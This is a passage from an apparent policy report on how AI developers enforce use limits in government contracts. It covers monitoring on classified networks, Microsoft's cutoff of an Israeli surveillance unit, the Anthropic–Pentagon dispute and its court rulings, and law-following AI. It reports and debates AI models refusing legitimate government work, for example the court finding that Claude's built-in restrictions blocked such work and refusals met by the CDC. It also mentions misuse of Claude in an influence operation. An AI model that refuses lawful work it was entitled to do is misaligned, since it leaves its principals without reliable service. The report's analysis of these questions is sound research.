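Eight companies have agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. If each had its own list of banned uses, analysts would have to know which model they were using before asking a question, and a task that one supplier permitted could breach another's terms. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), the Pentagon says it wants several suppliers so that it doesn't depend on one. Having the same terms for all of them makes each easier to replace.

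The Pentagon also argues that its suppliers shouldn't decide how it uses AI. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle it was worrying that companies could make decisions about warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility. EFF, which wants much tighter limits on surveillance, also thinks people shouldn't have to rely on chief executives to protect their privacy.

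These are good arguments for giving every supplier the same terms, but they don't show that those terms should include no limits beyond the law. A standard contract with two fixed bans would be just as easy for an analyst to follow. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company.

A limit that both sides accept in advance is different from a veto over operations. Dario Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. Still, the Pentagon has reason to worry about vague limits. A developer that could decide halfway through an operation that the surveillance had become "mass", and then withdraw its model, would have something close to a veto. Precise definitions therefore protect the customer as well as the public. A notice period and a duty to help the customer move to another supplier would also protect the customer. Amodei repeatedly offered such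 help during the talks.

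## Monitoring and enforcing the terms on classified networks

Even precise terms do little good if nobody notices when the customer breaks them. A developer can look for breaches on its own commercial service, as Anthropic did when it found the surveillance platform in Mali, but on a classified network it usually has to rely on the customer's honesty, a contractor or a leak to learn of them.

### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

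The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion from Pentagon work. Most of it rests on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, who had a reason to play down the company's control because the Pentagon had claimed Anthropic could sabotage military software. But the government offered no evidence against the statements, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated them as undisputed.

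The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs software that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to follow a usage policy. Claude Gov, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025, had much weaker monitoring software. It gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the software couldn't block a request or change an answer.

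Anthropic's technical role ended when it handed the finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. After that, the company could not see what users typed, alter the model or shut it down. The model did not change by itself, and to change its behaviour Anthropic would have had to train a replacement. The Pentagon and the cloud providers would then have tested the replacement before deciding whether to install it.

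Anthropic could not reach its model on classified networks, so the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans were, in the court's words, "a purely contractual limit". This lack of access helped Anthropic in court, because it meant the company could not sabotage the model in the middle of an operation. It also meant that Anthropic could not have stopped a breach of the bans and might never have learned of one.

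Anthropic knew roughly what the Pentagon used Claude for. In a public statement during the dispute, it listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. But "intelligence analysis" could mean summarising a foreign general's phone calls or finding a journalist's source. In its legal complaint, Anthropic wrote that Claude was "reportedly" the department's most widely used frontier model, which suggests it may not have known this first-hand.

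Even asking how its model was used was risky for Anthropic. An executive there once asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. The Pentagon later cited the conversation as a reason for distrust, although Amodei had already confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A developer's contract should therefore give it the right to ask such questions and name an official who must answer them, so that asking looks routine.

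### Seven ways to enforce a contract

| Lever | Strength | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work even if the developer sees nothing | Block some legitimate work, and users can rephrase a request |
| Usage logs | Show who asked for what, and how often | Contain secrets, so few people may read them |
| Cleared company staff on site | Can spot a worrying project that looks harmless in the logs | May not tell outsiders what they see, and may come to identify with the customer |
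| Control of updates | Lets the developer withhold a better model | The old model keeps running, without improvements |
| Cloud-level suspension | Stops use quickly | Could endanger people during an operation |
| Contract termination | Ends support and the right to use the model | Doesn't delete an installed copy, and costs the developer revenue |
| Lawsuit | Lets a judge decide who is right | Slow, and secrecy may keep out the evidence |

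OpenAI says it has kept more of these controls than Anthropic had. It expects its own classifiers to let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, and its cleared staff include safety researchers as well as engineers. If this works as described, it is clearly better than a risk score that the developer can't read. But the published terms don't establish what those employees can see, whether they can halt a project, or whom they may tell.

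Classifiers also have trouble detecting mass surveillance because they mostly assess one request at a time. A request to summarise one person's phone records looks the same whether the agency has one suspect or 200,000. To tell the difference, the software would have to count requests across users and have access to a list of the people under investigation.

A simple meter that counts the tokens used each day might help. Suppose a contract covers 200 analysts, each of whom gives the model 50 documents a day at 5,000 tokens each, for a total of 50 million tokens a day. Reading the 1.75 million letters in the earlier Stasi example, and writing a note on each, would take about 1.05 billion tokens, or 21 times as much. An agency has less reason to hide daily totals because they reveal nothing about the content, though some agencies would treat even the totals as secret. A sudden rise could also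 come from a new war, so it would only give the developer a reason to ask about the cause.

Controlling updates gives a developer only limited power to enforce its terms. By the end of the Anthropic case, the government's lawyers had stopped arguing that the company could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that it might "poison" the next one. A developer that added a restriction to an update without telling the customer would confirm that fear, so developers should announce any new restriction beforehand and let the customer test it.

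Suspension works best where the developer runs the service. Where a contractor or cloud provider runs it, the developer has to persuade that company to act, and the company may have far more government business to lose. Terminating the contract may also put the developer in breach, because standard US procurement terms generally oblige a supplier to keep working during a dispute. Prototype agreements such as Anthropic's are more negotiable, so a developer could seek an explicit right to suspend service, with a notice period for operations in which lives depend on the model.

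### Suing a government customer

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. The United States has consented to many contract claims through the Tucker Act. These claims normally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money and generally can't order an agency to stop using a product. Money is a poor remedy for an agency's misuse of a model. If the agency uses it to unmask a journalist's sources, for example, the developer has lost almost nothing, and the sources can't sue under a contract they never signed.

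A developer that sells through a contractor is in an even weaker position because it usually has no contract with the government. It must either sue the contractor or persuade the contractor to bring the claim. This matters for Claude because it was the Pentagon's platform partners that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

Secrecy can also make the terms hard to enforce in court. The state secrets privilege lets the US government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security, and a court may dismiss a case that it can't decide without that evidence. *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) arose after the Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft and blamed its two builders. The builders said the Navy had withheld technical knowledge they needed, but the courts couldn't examine this defence without exposing secrets. The Supreme Court ruled that the builders couldn't recover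 their extra costs and the Navy couldn't reclaim the $1.35 billion it had already paid them.

If courts treated an AI contract the same way, whoever controlled the model when the case began would have the advantage. An agency with an installed copy could keep using it, while a developer that ran the service and had already suspended it might be able to leave it off. A developer that expects to rely on the courts therefore still needs a technical way to cut off access.

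### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid this. Three months earlier, after interviewing dozens of employees and hiring an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) had announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had breached its terms. It had acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

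Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the story. Smith (2025) explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers never opened the ministry's files and worked from Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. Those records included evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

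Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* identifies the customer as Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Amnesty International noted that it still supplied other products to Israel's Ministry of Defense. Withdrawing only some services made it easier for Microsoft to act, because it could respond to the breach of its terms without dropping the customer entirely.

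The case shows that a supplier can enforce its terms against an army and can find useful evidence without reading the customer's secrets. But Microsoft acted seven weeks after the story appeared, and by then the unit may no longer have needed the service. According to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had quickly moved its data after the first article, so the surveillance may have continued.

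Smith also thanked The Guardian, because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. A developer with a classified deployment can't count on such help, because sources who describe a classified project to a reporter risk prison. The developer also may not have billing records detailed enough to check their story. Microsoft was dealing with another country's ministry, which had much less power over it than its own government has.

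### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using Maven, which ran Claude. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products the day before the war began, but he gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

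In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use of Claude had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so Amodei was presumably relying on a general account of how Maven works, not on records of this strike. He could still be right about the policies. Amnesty International called the strike unlawful, and Human Rights Watch said it should be investigated as a war crime, but neither judgment shows that Claude helped select the school.

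Even full access to the logs might not have revealed a breach. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, although many officers may have worked in parallel. An officer who approved a recommendation after a glance would still have made the final decision, and a ban on lethal autonomous warfare doesn't specify how long the officer must look or what evidence they must see. A developer that cares about these requirements has to write them into the terms and have some way to check whether officers comply.

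One modest option is a clause that applies after any strike that kills civilians. The customer would have to preserve the model's logs, and a reviewer with a security clearance would establish whether the model was used on the target, what it recommended and who checked its answer. The reviewer could then tell the developer whether the customer had kept to the terms, without revealing the intelligence to the developer. The Pentagon could reasonably insist on choosing the reviewer from a list acceptable to both sides.

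### Building the limits into the model

Training a model to refuse is the developer's only way to prevent misuse it never hears about. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions, should refuse illegal orders, above all when they do the work of government officials. They want the law to require such refusals.

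O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the threat of prison, job loss or a lawsuit can deter officials from breaking the law but does not deter software. An agent that is only loyal, which they call an "AI henchman", would break the law whenever this helped its boss and the boss was likely to get away with it. Lawsuits afterwards are a weak remedy, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state. They therefore want agencies to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it in high-stakes work. They compare the agent's obligation to follow the law with soldiers' duty to disobey some unlawful orders.

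The proposal also draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an analysis of the proposal, quotes its premise that human agents remain accountable for their own violations, so that the people they work for can't profit by passing the harm on to others.

Models can already read laws in ordinary language, so programmers would not have to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to look up changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. Their proposal would give priority to central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law, and might let an agent take some legal risks.

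A model that refused only illegal orders would fit well with an "all lawful uses" clause, because it would still do everything the customer had a right to ask of it. An agency that objected would have to explain why it needed a model that would follow illegal orders. This makes such a model a promising compromise for a developer whose customer won't accept any other limits.

But a law-following model has the same gap as the clause. If the law lets an agency buy location data on 200,000 citizens, the model will help profile them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explains that such gaps are likely because laws written for people may not cover actions that are harmless when a person takes them but damaging at an AI system's speed or scale. Legal ideas such as intent also don't transfer easily to software.

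A model also can't easily check what users tell it. If an officer says that a judge has approved a search, a human clerk can phone the court. The model would need access to a register of warrants. The consultant in Mali easily removed a warrant check, so the customer must not be able to disconnect the register.

Obeying the law can even make a government more intrusive. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which summarises discussions among more than forty scholars, lists "perfect enforcement" among the risks of automated compliance. A ministry that could detect every minor offence would always have lawful grounds to investigate its opponents.

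The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. It tells Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. These questions don't depend on what the law permits, so Claude could in principle refuse to help a leader seize power even if the leader had first changed the law to allow it.

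However, that version applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges in it that some specialised models don't fully fit. It may therefore not govern Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained to refuse less and which cooperated more with misuse in the company's tests.

### The danger of a model that refuses lawful orders

A commander can't safely depend on a model that may refuse a lawful order. Emil Michael warned in his memorandum on Anthropic that soldiers' lives could be in danger if software stopped working. He was describing a remote switch that Anthropic turned out not to have, but a model badly trained on when to refuse could do the same harm. Models do sometimes refuse legitimate government work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found.

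Copies of a model also vary less than people do. Colleagues can correct an officer who misreads a new emergency law, but if a model misreads it, every office that uses the model may lose its help at the same time. Having a model judge whether an order is legitimate also gives political influence to the company that trained it, which could be biased or could mistake an ordinary dispute over election rules for a coup.

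These reasons justify keeping refusals narrow, but they don't justify a model that never refuses. When a model refuses, the government still makes the decision and can give the task to people. Refusal becomes dangerous mainly when the agency has no trained staff left to take over, and such an agency has also lost the people whose refusals used to restrain it.

A model that refuses a task should say so openly, and never pretend to comply while doing the work badly. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to object in this way and rules out deception and sabotage. Customers can also find many refusals in advance by testing the model. The Pentagon already tests each Claude model with prompts that imitate real uses, and a model doesn't change once it is installed, though no test can cover every order in a war.

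Someone must also be able to override a mistaken refusal. Michael objected that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. If that account is accurate, his objection was reasonable, because a military operation shouldn't depend on a supplier's approval by phone. A senior lawyer outside the office that gave the order could hold the override power instead, with each decision recorded for an inspector general. In an abusive government that lawyer might approve anything, but the approval would be on record under the lawyer's name.

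How readily a model should refuse also depends on the task. A general-purpose model that might refuse shouldn't be used in a missile-defence system, where a few seconds' delay could kill people. But wrongly refusing to compile a list of citizens does less harm than wrongly complying, because a refusal only takes up an analyst's afternoon, while people on the list may lose their freedom.

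## Refusing a government's terms: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can keep limits in a government contract only if it is prepared to lose the contract, and possibly much more. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented example of a developer refusing a government's terms, because two lawsuits made emails, orders and sworn statements public.

### How the talks ended

By December 2025 the two sides disagreed mainly about Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael spent the next three months trading emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous attacks, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans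 than its user intended.

The emails stayed respectful, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but both sides also argued in public. In January, Pete Hegseth issued his memorandum on "any lawful use", and Amodei published an essay calling for hard limits on AI abuses in democracies.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February 2026. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later described the meeting in a court declaration, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act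 to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government order companies to put national-defence work first.

The threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. They would also have had opposite effects on Anthropic's limits, since a designation ends the sale but lets the developer keep its terms, whereas compulsion keeps the model in use without them.

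On 26 February, Amodei refused in a public statement, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a Pentagon supplier, from selling Claude through its cloud.

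Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated Monday 2 March, one working day after the announcement, and Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Anthropic received formal notice of its designation the same day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products.

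### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and actions under each have to be challenged in a different court. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
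| What it protects | National security systems | Agencies' information technology more broadly |
| Warning to the supplier | None required beforehand, but Congress must receive an explanation | Required beforehand, unless an urgent national-security interest justifies delay |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review these exclusions |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
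| Latest known position | Government's appeal against the March injunction on hold in August | Anthropic's petition of 13 October for a rehearing undecided on 20 November |

Both laws deal with sabotage and subversion. A typical case would be a network switch with hidden code that lets a foreign spy agency read the traffic. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, called the 2018 law "rarely used" and noted that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

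Neither law allowed everything Hegseth had announced. The government conceded in court that it had no statutory basis for banning all commercial activity with Anthropic, but Hegseth had not withdrawn the order by late August. Justice Department lawyers also said that the designation under Section 3252 left contractors free to use Claude on work for other customers. Contractors could also use it as a general tool for writing Pentagon software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

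### The ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a risk in Section 3252, which is about an adversary who secretly sabotages a system. Anthropic had openly told its customer which uses it would not accept. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

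She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps meant to prevent mistakes. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. Hegseth told congressional committees that no less drastic measure was available, but he did not name any he had considered. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the orders took effect, so it could not correct the mistaken belief that the company could access a running model and switch it off.

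Finally, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. In his memorandum, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. In his announcement, Hegseth complained of arrogance, "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Silicon Valley ideology.

But Lin didn't order the Pentagon to use Claude, and she affirmed that it could choose its own vendors and lawfully move to other suppliers. A government customer can therefore still leave a developer that wins a case like this.

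### The government's case

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital technology in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

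The government argued that Claude was unpredictable in a way ordinary military equipment is not. Anthropic trains the model to follow a set of values, so an officer can't be sure which orders it will refuse. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September, the court's majority wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing government work "on more than one occasion".

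Nobody can fully inspect a model, so the customer has to trust the people who trained it. Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic had lost this trust because it had insisted on limits beyond the law, asked for a role in approving operations, used the talks for publicity and questioned the use of Claude during active operations. The Pentagon's lawyers said Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral and policy judgments.

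The third consideration was the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump and Hegseth announced the bans. The majority found it "deeply sobering" that an important operation could fail if an overly restricted model shut down unexpectedly, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

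These are good reasons to want a different supplier. A customer doesn't have to prove that a company plans sabotage before buying elsewhere, and a commander is entitled to prefer a model whose limits are easier to predict.

They are weaker reasons for declaring a company a security risk. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both bans were in force. Its decision to keep using Claude for months of the war shows how much harm a failure could have done, but is hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic was about to sabotage the model.

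### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

On 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation to deny or disrupt its use, so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

It is less clear whether Congress meant this to cover restrictions that a supplier openly declares. Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's words described different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

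Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the law professor Eugene Volokh in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), she concluded that the law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not decide the First Amendment claim. According to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a risk. That appears to be a mistake, since this argument would have supported the majority.

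The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic had been treated fairly. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had done enough by promptly notifying the company and then letting it contest the exclusion. Lin thought the company should have had that chance before it was excluded, because nobody had shown that the matter was urgent.

### A contract dispute or a punishment for speech

The First Amendment is the same in both cases, so the different statutes can't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Amodei's public refusal on 26 February was both a political statement and a rejection of a contract term, so the judges had to decide which of the two the government was responding to.

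Katsas thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused the term. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, he wrote, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a contract in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei's essay in January, and acted only when Anthropic refused.

Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years without recording a security concern. She thought the difference this time was the public argument. She noted that the government feared a secretly altered model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which suggested that signing the contract would not have protected Anthropic.

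The judges also applied different tests. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's account of the government's motives, since it tied the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term by a deadline. But the breadth of the orders supports Lin's account. A customer that rejects a supplier's terms might well remove the product from its own systems, which is roughly what the D.C. Circuit upheld. It has no obvious need to make the Treasury stop using the product or to bar its contractors from doing any business with the supplier. The two outcomes are therefore easier to reconcile than the two accounts of motive.

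For now, the combined effect is that the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. It can't use the orders Lin struck down to cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government or from those contractors' other business.

That could change. Anthropic has asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. Morse thinks they probably will, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

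### What rival suppliers did

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. xAI and, reportedly, Google also accepted broad terms.

In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing as a competitor and in anger, and OpenAI did obtain some limits on the same two subjects, though weaker ones. Anthropic's refusal may have contributed to OpenAI's later amendment by drawing public attention to the issue, but critics of the contract were also pressing for a change.

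Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity, but no frontier developer filed one in its own name. Fifteen groups or individuals filed briefs on Anthropic's side, including former military service secretaries, 149 former judges and several technology trade associations. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government.

The rivals' decisions meant the Pentagon could replace Claude without changing its position. If every capable developer had insisted on the same two bans, Hegseth would have had to accept them, do without a frontier model, or try to force a developer to drop them.

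### What refusal cost

Anthropic estimated that the full set of orders would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Even a $2 billion loss would have been ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement, which was $200 million. The threat was powerful because it covered other companies' business with Anthropic as well as the government's.

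Much of that loss was a forecast, and Lin's injunction suspended the broadest orders after four weeks. By then more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

The government cited April and June reports of Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the company had suffered little harm. Lin gave the reports little weight because the growth came after she had suspended the orders. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had cost it billions in lost business. Each side has an interest in its own version, so the true loss remains uncertain.

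The government's losses are harder to put in dollars. The Pentagon gave up a model that its secretary had praised, and replacing it took longer than planned. When the 180-day deadline passed at the start of September, roughly a tenth of the classified work had not yet moved to other suppliers.

The dispute also disrupted civilian agencies and contractors. The Treasury removed Claude, the State Department told staff to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Department of Homeland Security planned to block Claude with a firewall. Trade associations told Lin's court that contractors had ended contracts, frozen partnerships and faced re-engineering products built with Claude.

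Meanwhile, other officials wanted more from Anthropic. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House staff discussed working together on Mythos. A developer can evidently keep some bargaining power even after a government has called it a threat, if its next model is unusually useful.

### Whether a developer's limits can hold against a state

Anthropic showed that a wealthy developer can refuse a powerful government and survive. It never signed the clause, and the government did not force it to. But its limits applied only to Claude, and the Pentagon could use other companies' models on looser terms once it switched to them. The refusal kept Anthropic out of uses it objected to but did not necessarily prevent those uses.

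Refusal also took effect slowly, because Claude stayed on classified networks, outside Anthropic's control, during the six-month transition. Under the same arrangement, a developer that refused new terms could not stop an interior ministry from using its model to profile the opposition before an election four months away. A clause that ended access for the most dangerous uses first, while the customer replaced the model elsewhere, would be more useful, but the developer would need a technical means of enforcing it.

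The outcome depended heavily on independent courts. Lin suspended the broadest orders within four weeks, and the government appealed. A leader who had already weakened the courts could do much more damage to a developer, and the developer's limits would matter most under such a leader. A start-up with one large government customer might give in long before a judge could help.

The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court decided whether it could force a developer to supply a model without the developer's usual terms. Whether it could make the company's engineers train a new version that refuses fewer requests is a harder question, because that is further from the Act's ordinary use than an order to deliver existing software. If courts allowed both, a developer's contract would offer little protection against a determined president.

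The D.C. Circuit's decision creates a more immediate problem, because the majority treated trained refusals as evidence that Claude was a risk. Such refusals can work on a network that the developer can't see, but if the ruling stands, building limits into a government model gives the customer a possible reason to exclude the developer. Letting the customer test for refusals before the sale would reduce this danger. A developer should also estimate how much revenue it would lose if the customer's contractors left too, because Anthropic's experience suggests that this could be far more than the contract is worth.

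## Deciding which foreign governments may buy models and chips

A developer risks much less by refusing a foreign government than by refusing its own. A foreign ministry can cancel its contract, but it can't shut the developer out of US agencies or frighten off its American customers. Deciding which foreign governments to refuse is harder than refusing them, and the developer often shares that decision with a cloud provider, a chip maker or the US government.

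### Who can stop which sale

| What is for sale | Who can refuse | What the seller can withdraw later |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model on the seller's servers | The developer, and any cloud provider that hosts the model | All further use, almost at once |
| A custom model on the buyer's own network | The developer | Updates and support |
| Model weights | The developer | Almost nothing |
| AI chips | The chip maker, and the US government if the buyer needs a licence | Future deliveries |
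| A data centre that a US company runs abroad | The operator, and the US government if the chips need a licence | The service, unless the host government seizes the site |

American officials seldom review the first three kinds of sale. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power online, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS has usually taken the same view of software that foreigners can use on an American server but can't download. A rule from January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but BIS never enforced it and deleted it in November 2026. An interior ministry that wants to use ChatGPT or Claude therefore needs the developer's agreement but usually doesn't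 need an export licence. Sanctions and bans on particular buyers still apply.

### How developers choose countries

Anthropic chooses mainly by region. It doesn't serve companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but some of them got access through subsidiaries in other countries. So in September 2025 it excluded any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can force such companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first such limit by a US AI company. An executive estimated the lost revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars.

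An ownership test is easy to apply and doesn't require the company to judge how a government behaves. But it doesn't account for how customers use the models. A Singapore start-up that only makes recipe apps loses access if a Shanghai company owns 51% of it, while a security ministry in a supported country keeps its access. Anthropic's list of supported countries in 2025 included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose officials it later linked to a covert influence operation run with Claude.

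OpenAI treats governments as partners. In 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, aiming for ten initial projects (OpenAI, 2025). The programme offers help with local data centres and a national start-up fund, and in return partner countries invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. In 2026 the company added education, health, disaster response and cybersecurity, according to *How countries can end the capability overhang*.

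OpenAI describes the programme as "rooted in democratic values". In its paper on security for these partnerships, OpenAI contrasts them with authoritarian AI, which it says owners would use "to consolidate power". Yet the first partner was the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies that allows no political parties. OpenAI may hope to influence such a partner, but it doesn't explain in its description of the programme what a government must do to count as democratic, or what would disqualify it.

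In August 2026 OpenAI also began helping the bodies that oversee governments' use of AI for national security (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). This could be valuable in a country with an independent parliament, but it can't do much where no such body exists.

### The Gulf deals

The UAE project is a one-gigawatt cluster of chips in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 as partners and says the first 200 megawatts should start running in 2026. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that this was still the plan and that the cluster would be part of a five-gigawatt campus.

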